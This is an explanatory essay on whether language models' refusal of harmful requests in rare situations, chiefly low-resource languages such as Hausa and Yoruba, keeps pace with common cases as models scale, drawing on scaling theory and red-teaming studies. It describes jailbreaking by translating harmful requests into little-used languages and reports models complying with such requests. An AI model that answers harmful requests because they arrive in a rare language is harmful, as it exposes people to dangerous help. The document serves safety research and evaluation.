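# Does safe behaviour in rare situations improve as language models scale, or lag behind common cases?

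## What rare situations are and what it means for scale to help

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting the text in very large collections. Developers then train most of them further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. These refusals are less reliable where training data are scarce. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) gave 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. (To jailbreak a model is to get past its refusals.) GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English but only 45% in Scots Gaelic, where it answered a request for instructions to build a bomb at home.

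The pattern persists in models newer than GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, and 44% in languages with very little.

Do larger and newer models behave as safely in rare situations as in common ones, and does any difference shrink or widen with scale? Little-used languages are the best-studied case. The same question arises for groups that people seldom write about, cultures with few written records, and moral dilemmas that hardly anyone has faced.

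### How a model learns what to refuse

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and in doing so picks up its languages and most of its knowledge. It learns to refuse reliably only in safety training, a later and much smaller stage. Safety training usually has two steps, as *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) explains. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

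Both steps minimise an average over the examples in a dataset. A language or kind of case missing from the dataset adds nothing to that average, so the model's behaviour there depends entirely on how well it generalises from the other examples.

Safety training aims for aligned behaviour, which means doing what the developers and the people affected would endorse. That includes both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By their automated scoring, it refused every one, but 96% of those refusals were of low quality, and many did not engage with the request at all. On 200 harmless Hausa requests, the same model scored 26% for helpfulness. It could barely write Hausa, which kept it from doing much harm in the language, but it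 was not aligned because it also failed to help with harmless requests.

The people affected also disagree to some extent about which harms matter. Lemofouet and colleagues built their Hausa safety data from an English dataset and dropped four of its harm categories (copyright, white-collar crime, animal abuse and privacy violation) as irrelevant to Hausa speakers. Other Hausa speakers might well want privacy violation included.

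### Rare in which collection?

Whether a situation is rare depends on the collection of text being considered. At least three collections matter for a language model: the pretraining text, the safety-training data, and the conversations people have with the model. The same situation can be common in one and nearly absent from another.

Take a person who writes, in Hausa, that they no longer want to live. As an event in human life this is sadly ordinary. Lemofouet and colleagues put the number of Hausa speakers above 200 million, while Inuwa-Dutse (2021), in *The first large scale collection of diverse Hausa language datasets*, estimated over 100 million. Either way that is somewhere between one and two and a half percent of humanity. (Speaker counts are only a loose guide to use, since many Hausa speakers may write to a chatbot in English or not at all.)

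Hausa is scarce in pretraining text. It appears on less than 0.1% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026). *FineWeb2* (2025), a large public collection of web text in languages other than English, holds about 589 billion words of Russian, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of its documents, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The training mix in *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that adapts models to African languages, draws on about 500 million Hausa tokens (words or pieces of words) from other public collections, less than a thousandth of the Russian figure. Developers can raise a language's share in training above its share of the web, as *AfriqueLLM* does by repeating the Hausa tokens to reach its target of roughly a billion.

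Safety-training data in Hausa are scarcer still. Lemofouet and colleagues describe their dataset, released in October 2026, as one of the first of its kind. Its 10,000 examples were all machine-translated from English, and people corrected 3,000 of them. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) note in *AfriGuard* that existing safety benchmarks for African languages typically hold a few hundred items per language. Research is also concentrated on English, which was the only or main language in 189 of the 207 studies that Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. This evidence doesn't cover the large companies' private safety data, but it suggests that a company wanting Hausa examples would have had to make most of them itself.

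So the Hausa crisis message is ordinary in life but rare in both kinds of training data. English requests for bomb-making instructions are common in safety datasets, though few users ever make one. Other situations are rare everywhere, such as a surgeon asking a chatbot whose wishes should count when conjoined twins disagree about a brain implant that would affect them both. Hardly anyone has written about such a case or put one into a safety dataset, and hardly any users will ask about one.

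These differences affect which remedies are possible. More safety examples in Hausa would directly address the crisis message. There are no examples to collect for the twins, so the model has to reason from cases that only partly resemble theirs.

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text for training, but they set the boundary differently. Aziz and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low. They use Common Crawl as a stand-in for models' pretraining data because developers rarely publish their own mixes. Yong and colleagues use a taxonomy that also counts labelled data, meaning examples annotated for particular tasks. Hindi and Arabic are high-resource in Yong and colleagues' 2023 study but medium-resource in Aziz and colleagues' 2026 study,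 so the two studies' averages for "high-resource languages" cover different sets of languages.

### The long tail

Rare situations matter because together they make up a sizeable share of all inputs. These many kinds of individually rare input are usually called the long tail. For example, in the taxonomy that Yong and colleagues use, low-resource languages are about 94% of the world's languages and have around 1.2 billion speakers, roughly one person in six.

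Rare features also combine to produce even rarer situations. If one conversation in 100 is in a certain language and one in 1,000 concerns a suicidal crisis, then about one in 100,000 is both, assuming the two are independent. If the right answer also depends on a local custom, there may well be no matching training examples.

### Rare, difficult and adversarial

Rarity is how seldom a situation occurs, which is separate from how difficult it is. A blunt death threat in Scots Gaelic is rare, but anyone who reads the language can recognise it. Whether to leave an unhappy marriage is among the most common questions people ask, and it is hard in every language. When a model fails on a rare input, the rarity may be the cause, or the case may be one where models fail in English too. Only a comparison with a common case of the same difficulty can distinguish these explanations.

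An adversarial prompt is one written to defeat a model's refusals. Adversarial prompts and rare inputs can overlap, because an attacker can seek out rare inputs deliberately. The Scots Gaelic request is an example of both. Yong and colleagues studied it as an attack open to people who speak no Gaelic, but they also pointed out that speakers of low-resource languages meet the same weak safeguards when they write normally. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) supports this second point with an earlier finding that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content even when nobody was attempting an attack.

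Pooling plain harmful requests with adversarial prompts can hide opposite effects. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that plain harmful requests mostly drew more harmful answers outside English. The effect reversed with adversarial prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose by 40 points in Hindi. This is likely because the model followed the elaborate prompts less competently in Hindi, so the rise is not evidence of better judgment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages, scored jailbreaks separately and found that safeguards were weakest against them. Plain requests are the better evidence about rare situations.

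### What grows when a model scales

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), the amount of training text, or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. Compute grows roughly with the product of the other two. Developers often give larger models more text as well, so all three usually increase together.

A new model generation may be larger, but it usually also has a different mix of languages, a different way of splitting text into tokens and new safety training. If it behaves better, any of these could be the reason.

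Azime and colleagues' readiness report collects test scores that show how much this can matter. The scores measure the capability, not the safety, of models in Google's Gemma family on seven tasks, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension, in English and 14 African languages.

| Model | Parameters | English | African languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
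| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |

Tripling the parameters within one generation helped English far more than the African languages. Moving to the next generation at the same size barely changed English scores but raised scores in the African languages by nine points. The larger size therefore widened the gap in this family, although comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that scale narrows it.

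### Level and gap

The table also shows why "does scale help?" is two questions, one about the level and one about the gap. The level is how well a model does in rare situations, and the gap is how much better it does in common ones. From the smaller to the larger Gemma 2 model, the level rose but the gap widened.

The overall level of safety and the gap between common and rare cases can also improve together. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models harmful requests in English and in African languages, and counted how often each model gave substantive help. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to its later GPT-5.2, that rate fell from 16.5% to 5.8% in English and from 23.5% to 9.3% across six African languages. The gap halved from 7.0 to 3.5 percentage points, though the ratio between the two rates rose slightly. Refusals in the African languages rose from 61% to 83%, so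 the improvement there was not merely due to the later model failing to understand more requests.

This comparison is between model generations, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so it cannot count as evidence about the effect of parameter count. The test also probably makes GPT-5.2 look somewhat worse than it is, because Akinode and colleagues used that model to filter part of the prompt set, removing prompts that it trivially refused.

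Whether the level of safety in rare situations matters more than the gap between rare and common cases depends on who is asking. A Hausa speaker in a crisis needs a safe answer, and she is no worse off if English speakers get a better one. A regulator who wants equal protection for all users will care about the gap, though a developer could close it without helping anybody by making the model worse in English.

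### Why small rates matter

If a model has a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs in only one of every 100,000 happens 10,000 times a day, or more than three and a half million times a year. The billion is a round figure, but Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses the same order of magnitude, noting that tests before release may cover thousands of examples while a model in use might process billions of queries daily.

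A test of ordinary size will usually miss such a failure. In 5,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 5%. A tester would need about 300,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

Failures may also be unevenly distributed. If they all occur in one language that accounts for one conversation in 1,000, the overall rate can still be one in 100,000, but the rate for people using that language is one in 100. A tester who knows to sample that language needs only about 300 conversations for the same 95% chance of seeing a failure. That is a thousandth of the number needed when sampling from all conversations, which is much of the practical reason to test rare situations separately.

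Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to get around the problem by extrapolation. Its researchers estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer and found from the riskiest queries that the highest risk followed a regular curve as the number of queries grew. Extending the curve, for instance from 900 queries to 90,000, gave forecasts within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, so a curve based on a test with no Hausa queries can't be used to forecast the risk from queries in Hausa.

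### Three views

There are three main views about how scale affects safe behaviour in rare situations. One is that scale eventually improves it, because larger models learn more from few examples and carry over more from common cases to rare ones. A more pessimistic view is that common cases gain more from each increase in scale, so the gap persists or widens even as rare cases improve. The third view is that size matters little, and the outcome depends on which languages, groups, cultures and kinds of case the safety-training data contain, and how much of each.

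## The view that larger models learn the rare cases too

On this view, models learn common patterns first and rarer ones with each increase in scale, so a rare situation is one that a model hasn't learned yet. The best support comes from learning theory, which predicts how rare a pattern a model should be able to learn, and from 2026 experiments that trained models on deliberately rare tasks.

### Power laws in text

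In typical English text, the most frequent word occurs about twice as often as the second most frequent and three times as often as the third. This pattern, called Zipf's law, is a power law, meaning that frequency is proportional to rank raised to a fixed negative power. Most of the vocabulary is rare. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) reports that in a sample of about 20,000 words from one book, more than half of the distinct words appear only once. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts about 130 million distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens in a sample of educational web text, and their frequencies also roughly follow a power law.

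As people read more text, they keep meeting new words, but at a slowing rate. This pattern, Heaps' law, is usually taken to follow from Zipf's law, although *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) points out some complications. Models may acquire skills in much the same way.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Hutter studied about the simplest learner possible, one that memorises the label of every item it meets and makes mistakes only on items it has never seen. An item with probability θ is missing from n training examples with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the expected error is the sum of θ(1 − θ)^n over all items. Items much more common than one in n have almost certainly appeared in training, and most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency of about one in n. When item frequencies follow a power law, the expected error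 falls as a power law in n.

This learner cannot generalise from one item to another, and Hutter called it "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made the idea more realistic by replacing items with skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They assumed that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th most common skill matters for a share pₖ of predictions, where

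pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α).

The constant α > 0 sets how quickly the frequencies fall. A small α gives a heavy tail, where rare skills hold much of the total weight.

The number of skills learned follows in three steps. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D × pₖ examples of skill k, so the model learns every skill for which that product is at least τ. For the last skill it learns, skill n, the two are equal: D × pₙ = τ. Putting in the power law and solving for n gives

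n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)).

Loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Each missing skill adds to the part of the loss that further learning could remove, in proportion to how often the skill is needed. Adding up pₖ for all the skills beyond n gives a total proportional to n^−α, so this part of the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 1, the number of skills learned grows as the square root of the data. A hundredfold more data gives ten times as many skills and cuts the remaining loss to a tenth. The rarest skill the model has learned is also a hundred times rarer than before. On these assumptions, that last figure is the same for any α, because pₙ = τ/D.

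Michaud and colleagues treat model size separately, assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can learn then grows in proportion to its size, and the remaining loss falls as size to the power −α. Whichever runs out first, data or parameters, limits how many skills the model learns. They acknowledge that this is too simple, since larger networks in practice also learn more from the same data.

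In a test of the theory, small networks were trained on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. They learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. They went from failing each puzzle to solving it fairly abruptly, but these jumps came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models was weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies α of about 0.083, a very heavy tail. Skill frequencies should then fall with rank to the power −1.08. The researchers estimated these frequencies by grouping predictions that relied on similar parts of the smallest model, and got an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most individual predictions also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. Each prediction may draw on many skills, or learning may not consist of separate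 skills at all. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that it does is probably their riskiest.

Newer evidence comes from much larger training runs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a fairly short stretch and then flattened again. The drop came early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, roughly following a power law. The same pattern appeared whether the researchers increased training time, data or model size. When they repeated a run with a different random seed, the loss on the same tokens dropped at about the same time, so the order seems to come from the text rather than chance.

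This supports the claim that models learn different things at different scales. It is weaker evidence that rarity decides the order, because models can also learn a token late when the pattern behind it is complicated. The smooth power law in the overall loss doesn't show that rarity decides the order either. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, built artificial data with a layered structure, somewhat like grammar. Giving the features Zipf frequencies produced a power law when the task was to classify inputs. In next-token prediction, the loss already followed a power law without Zipf frequencies, and adding them didn't change its long-run rate. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) also warns that similar-looking power laws can have different causes. Experiments that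 control frequency directly are therefore more informative.

### Why memorising rare examples can help

A model trained on only one or two examples of a situation has little to generalise from, but it can still memorise them. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such memorisation can be necessary for good performance on new data.

Feldman's model divides the data into many subpopulations, such as species within a collection of bird photographs. A learner memorises an example if it gets that example right when trained on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. A subpopulation that appears exactly once among n training examples may be an outlier so rare that the learner will hardly ever meet it again, so memorising the example gains almost nothing. Or it may be an atypical group that makes up about one in n of all cases, so memorising the example helps with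 future members of that group. The learner can't tell which it is from a single example. When frequencies have a long tail, the atypical groups add up to a substantial share of the data, so the learner does best by memorising every one-off example, including the outliers.

Failing to fit rare examples can raise a learner's error rate substantially. Feldman calculated the increase for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%.

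Limiting memorisation raises error most for small groups. In another of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Restricting how strongly the learner can memorise adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. Even without the restriction, the best achievable error is 1.8% in the larger group and 11.3% in the smaller. The two groups are equally varied, so the whole difference comes from the amount of data.

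*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the evidence from both images and language as supporting it. According to the survey, it is unclear how far the mathematical results extend to more typical datasets, and memorising does harm when many labels are wrong. That harm matters for safety data in little-used languages, because the data is often machine-translated. If a model's only example of some kind of request in Hausa contains a garbled refusal, the model may well memorise the garbled version.

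### Which features a small model keeps

Feldman's argument is about what a learner should do, and doesn't explain why a larger model would be better at it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that a small model could represent a rare task, but that common tasks take up its capacity and keep overwriting what it learns about the rare one.

Huang and colleagues begin with the standard formula for language-model loss, which has three parts: a minimum that no model can beat, a part that shrinks as parameters increase, and a part that shrinks as data increase. Unlimited data would remove the third part but not the second. A small model's loss therefore can never fall below a certain level, while a sufficiently large model can get below that level with a finite amount of data. So the data must contain something the small model cannot learn. Huang and colleagues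 treat this argument only as motivation, since the formula may not hold in the limit.

Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once, to find out what the small model misses. Each task consists of features, and each feature has a strength, which is how much of the correct answer it accounts for. A network of width N has room for N features. They proved that the best such network keeps the N with the highest scores, where a feature's score is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task.

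For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that within each task the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features score about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's strongest feature scores 0.05. A network with room for four features represents only the common task, so it includes a minor refinement of that task but leaves out the most basic fact about the rare one. The rare task's critical width is five, where its strongest feature scores at least as high as the next common feature and is first included.

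The researchers confirmed the ranking in simulations with 32 tasks. Networks below the critical width failed on the rare tasks even when trained ten times longer. Networks could learn a simple rare task before a complicated common one, because the complicated task's strength was spread over more features. A model might therefore learn to handle a blunt threat in a little-used language well before a subtle one in a more widely used language.

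### The update-and-forget loop

The ranking describes the result of training, but Huang and colleagues also studied how networks reach it. Even a narrow network adjusts towards a rare task when it trains on a batch of examples of that task. Many batches without the task follow, and because the narrow network still has a lot to learn about the common tasks, their examples continue to produce large updates. These updates overwrite what the network had just learned about the rare task, so it starts again from almost nothing at the next rare batch. In the simplest case, a network with one neuron and two tasks, the trace of the rare task shrinks exponentially with the number of common updates since the last rare one.

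A wide network has already learned the common tasks nearly completely, so their examples produce only small updates. What the network learns about the rare task therefore lasts until the next batch that contains it, and can build up.

The researchers tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving the network all the missed examples in a single batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved after each of these batches but lost the improvement before the next, while wide networks kept most of it and went on to learn the task.

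### Rare tasks in real pretraining

Simple networks might not behave like language models, so Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They trained models with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text.

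Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen words, each with a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of the words and had to predict a label showing whether the first had the smaller number. In the modular addition task, it had to produce the word whose number was the sum of the numbers for two given words, starting again from 0 after 99. Ordinary text contains nothing like this, so a model could learn the tasks only from the inserted examples. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs to check whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised the answers.

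The inserted frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³, roughly a thousand examples in every batch of training text, down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, roughly one example in every ten batches. Over about 50,000 batches, the lowest frequency amounts to about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on the pairs held back for testing, so they had learned more than the individual answers. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised, and only at the higher frequencies. Here too, the models learned the same number of comparison examples less well when the researchers delivered them in widely separated bursts.

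Size made a difference mainly when the task was rare. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models that predicted text equally well also did about equally well at the comparison task, whatever their size. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones kept improving.

The researchers then measured interference directly. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of data changes a model's parameters. The similarity of two gradients is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means they are unrelated. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers compared each batch's gradient with the direction that would most improve the task. Batches containing the task scored 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million model. Ordinary text should score close to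 zero. It scored 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion model, but 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million model. Ordinary text was changing the small model's task neurons more or less at random, and the score varied widely from batch to batch even when the task was present.

This is the best evidence for the view, because the researchers set the frequency themselves and observed the proposed mechanism. They acknowledge that other explanations probably also hold, including that larger models can represent more and learn more from each example. They did not test language models with more than 4 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, or models trained for unusually long. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so even rarer tasks might behave differently. In the language models, they varied only frequency, not complexity, because the complexity of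 a natural task is hard to define.

Unlike most real rare cases, the invented tasks also have nothing in common with the rest of the training text. Hausa, for example, shares loanwords, names and subject matter with other languages, so a model can reuse some of what it learned from them. The experiments may therefore understate how well a small model handles a rare language.

### A gap that opens and then closes

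If models learn common cases first and rare ones later, the gap between them should widen and then narrow. None of the studies above measured this for safety, so what follows is an inference from the theory.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply the formula needed to work it out. They solved a simplified version of the puzzles that Michaud and colleagues used, and found that the strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve:

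strength = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) × e^(−c × p × t)).

Here r is the skill's initial strength, p is its frequency, t is training time and c is a constant. Once fitted to a single skill, the curve predicted when a small neural network would acquire four others. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill a hundred times rarer follows the same curve a hundred times more slowly.

The table applies the formula to two skills that both start at 1% of full strength. One unit of time is how long the exponent for the common skill takes to reach −1.

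| Training time | Common skill | Skill 100 times rarer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 1.1% | 58.9 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 1.1% | 95.7 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 2.7% | 97.3 |
| 500 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 40.0 |
| 800 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 3.2 |

Two research teams could each increase training eightfold and correctly report opposite effects of scale. One might go from 1 unit of training to 8 and see the gap between the common and rare skills grow from 2 points to 96, with almost no progress on the rare skill. If the other went from 100 units to 800, the gap might shrink from 97 points to 3. The same can happen with model size, since a larger model also adds skills in order of frequency.

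Real situations would produce smoother curves. Behaving well in Hausa, for example, involves many skills of different frequencies, so its curve would be an average of many curves that rise at different times. The formula also assumes that the rare case can eventually reach the same standard as the common one. If it can't, the gap never closes completely.

A weakness of this inference is that almost any single result fits it. The larger Gemma 2 model improved on the smaller one more in English than in African languages, but that gap might close in still larger models or might never close. Finding out requires a series of models over a wide range of sizes, trained on the same mix of data. The theory predicts that as models grow, the gap will widen, peak once and then shrink, and that the peak will come at larger sizes for rarer cases. A gap that kept widening long after the common case had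 stopped improving would count against the theory.

Even if every known gap closes, there will always be rarer cases that the model hasn't learned. How much they matter depends on α. With α = 1, a model that has the 1,000 most common skills lacks the skill it needs for only about 0.06% of predictions. With the value of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues estimated from Pythia, a model with the million most common skills would lack it for about 30% of predictions, and one with a billion for about 17%. These percentages assume that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, so they are rough at best. But they suggest that for language, the share of predictions that need an unlearned skill shrinks very slowly. A test that covers the same rare languages every year could show steady progress while models continued to fail in situations that nobody had thought to include.

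### From predicting text to behaving safely

These results all concern learning to predict. In every experiment, the training data contained the rare task with its correct answers. Pretraining text provides correct answers for learning Hausa, but not for behaving safely in Hausa. Hausa web pages will include some harmful text, and a model also lowers its loss by predicting that text accurately.

Refusals therefore depend mainly on safety training. If a safety-training set has 100,000 examples and one in 10,000 is in Hausa, the model gets ten Hausa examples. It still gets ten if the developer makes the model a hundred times larger or doubles the pretraining text.

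Scale could still help in two ways. A larger model may need fewer examples, so it might learn from ten what a smaller model would learn from a hundred. It may also carry refusals over from English to another language, which depends partly on whether it uses the same internal mechanism to refuse in both. The invented tasks in the OLMo runs can't test this because they were designed so that nothing would carry over.

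Carrying over skills from common cases may matter even more for unusual moral dilemmas. A question about conjoined twins and a brain implant is extremely rare, but it involves common considerations such as consent, bodily integrity and conflicts between close relatives. If answering well mostly means combining common skills, a larger model could do so without having seen a similar case. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, so their theory doesn't predict how well models combine them.

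As models grow, safety in Hausa could fall before it rises, if they become fluent in the language before they are large enough to refuse harmful requests in it reliably. Qwen2.5-7B's poor Hausa limited the harm it could do. A larger model that wrote Hausa well would be more useful to a person in a crisis, but also to anyone with a harmful request that it failed to refuse. This too is an inference, and it depends on refusals carrying over late or poorly.

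Training also favours features without regard to the harm a mistake would cause. In the ranking that Huang and colleagues derived, a feature's place depends on how often it is useful and how much it improves predictions. Messages about suicide in Hausa add almost nothing to the average loss, so training is less likely to reserve capacity for them than for some small refinement in English.

The theory therefore gives good grounds for expecting larger models to understand rare situations better, which they must do before they can respond well. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to behave safely there without relevant safety training. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a task more often may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. In their runs, the small models fell behind when the comparison task appeared once per batch, but mostly caught up when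 it appeared ten times per batch. For a language with only a handful of safety examples, increasing them tenfold would cost far less than training a much larger model.

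## The view that common cases gain more from scale

Larger models could improve in rare situations but improve even more in common ones. People who expect this mostly accept that models learn rare languages and facts as they scale. But they worry that models learn to help with rare requests sooner than they learn which of those requests to refuse.

The idea goes back at least to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which examined why models still complied with some harmful requests after safety training. One of its explanations was "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. Two OpenAI models showed this. On one kind of unusual input, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no clear answer to 29 of 32 harmful requests, apparently because it couldn't understand them, and complied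 with only one. GPT-4 could understand such requests, but its safeguards were weaker on that kind of input. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety training covers far fewer kinds of situation than pretraining.
2. Scale makes models competent in rare contexts through pretraining alone.
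3. A model can therefore become able to help with harm in a rare context before it has learned to refuse there.
4. Added capacity goes first to whatever the safety data reward most often.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that a rare case can become more dangerous for a while. The claim that common cases keep pulling ahead also needs premise 4.

### How far safety training carries

Safety datasets are narrower than pretraining text, but this may not matter. Someone who has learned not to help a stranger build a bomb doesn't have to relearn it in each language, and some evidence suggests that models also learn broad lessons from narrow data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied models that begin to misbehave in general after training on bad behaviour in a single area. The models learned the narrow behaviour alone only when the researchers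 added a term to the training objective. The general misbehaviour fitted the data better and was harder to disturb. If good behaviour generalises in the same way, a few thousand refusals in English might teach a model to refuse harmful requests in any language or setting.

That "if" is far from certain, since the experiment concerned misbehaviour, and spreading from one subject to another is different from spreading to another language. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on the same problem, argues that "outside the training data" is too crude a category, and that what counts is how far outside a situation lies and in what direction.

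Accuracy can drop even between dialects of the same language. Lucas and colleagues had 20 models classify content as harmful or harmless in 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the models were right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% of the time, on average, in the dialects. Training on dialect examples closed nearly all of the average difference. Classifying content differs from refusing a request, but a loss of 16 points within English makes it hard to assume that safety training will carry over to Hausa automatically.

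### Competence without safety examples

A large model can still understand a rare language poorly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba (a West African language with about 42 million speakers) and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of about 120 answers per model in each language. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B showed that it understood 99% of the English requests but 8% of the Yoruba ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model a quarter of the size, also understood 8% of the Yoruba requests. Aya 101, whose developers deliberately included Yoruba among its 101 languages, understood 28%. Making a model bigger may not compensate for very little training text in a language.

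But the argument holds even if scale doesn't work every time, as long as models can become competent without safety examples, which clearly happens. Llama 3.3 70B understood 31% of the Yoruba requests and refused none of them. In the OLMo experiments described earlier, which held the text constant, larger models also learned tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn.

### Competence before refusal

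Suppose a developer trains three sizes of the same model and tests each on harmful requests in a little-used language. If a model has to understand a request before it can do harm, then

unsafe-response rate = u × (1 − r),

where u is the share of requests it understands and r is the share of those that it refuses. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Understands | Refuses, when it understands | Unsafe-response rate |
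|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Large | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The middle model looks far worse than the small one, even though it has learned to refuse a little and the small one has learned nothing. The small and large models tie, so they would look equally safe in a test that reported only the last column. Testing them on harmless requests as well would show the difference, because the large model could help with most of those and the small one with hardly any.

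Under the formula, compliance with the understood requests must halve whenever understanding doubles, just to keep the unsafe-response rate constant. Understanding rises sixteenfold between the small and middle models, so the middle model would have to refuse about 94% of the requests it understands to keep that rate at 5%.

Two recent papers are relevant to interpreting such tests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that evaluators often mistake poor grammar for safety when models write free-form answers in languages they handle poorly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports earlier findings that models are both less safe and worse at following instructions in languages with fewer resources. Reduced safety raises the rate of unsafe responses, while weaker instruction-following lowers it.

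Anyanwu and colleagues found something close to the invented pattern in Yoruba:

| Model | Understood (Yoruba) | Refused (Yoruba) | Harmful answers (Yoruba) | Harmful answers (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 55% | 6% | 13% |

From the smaller Llama model to the larger one, the rate of harmful answers halved in English but nearly tripled in Yoruba. To keep the Yoruba rate at the smaller model's 11%, the larger model would have had to refuse about two-thirds of the Yoruba requests it understood.

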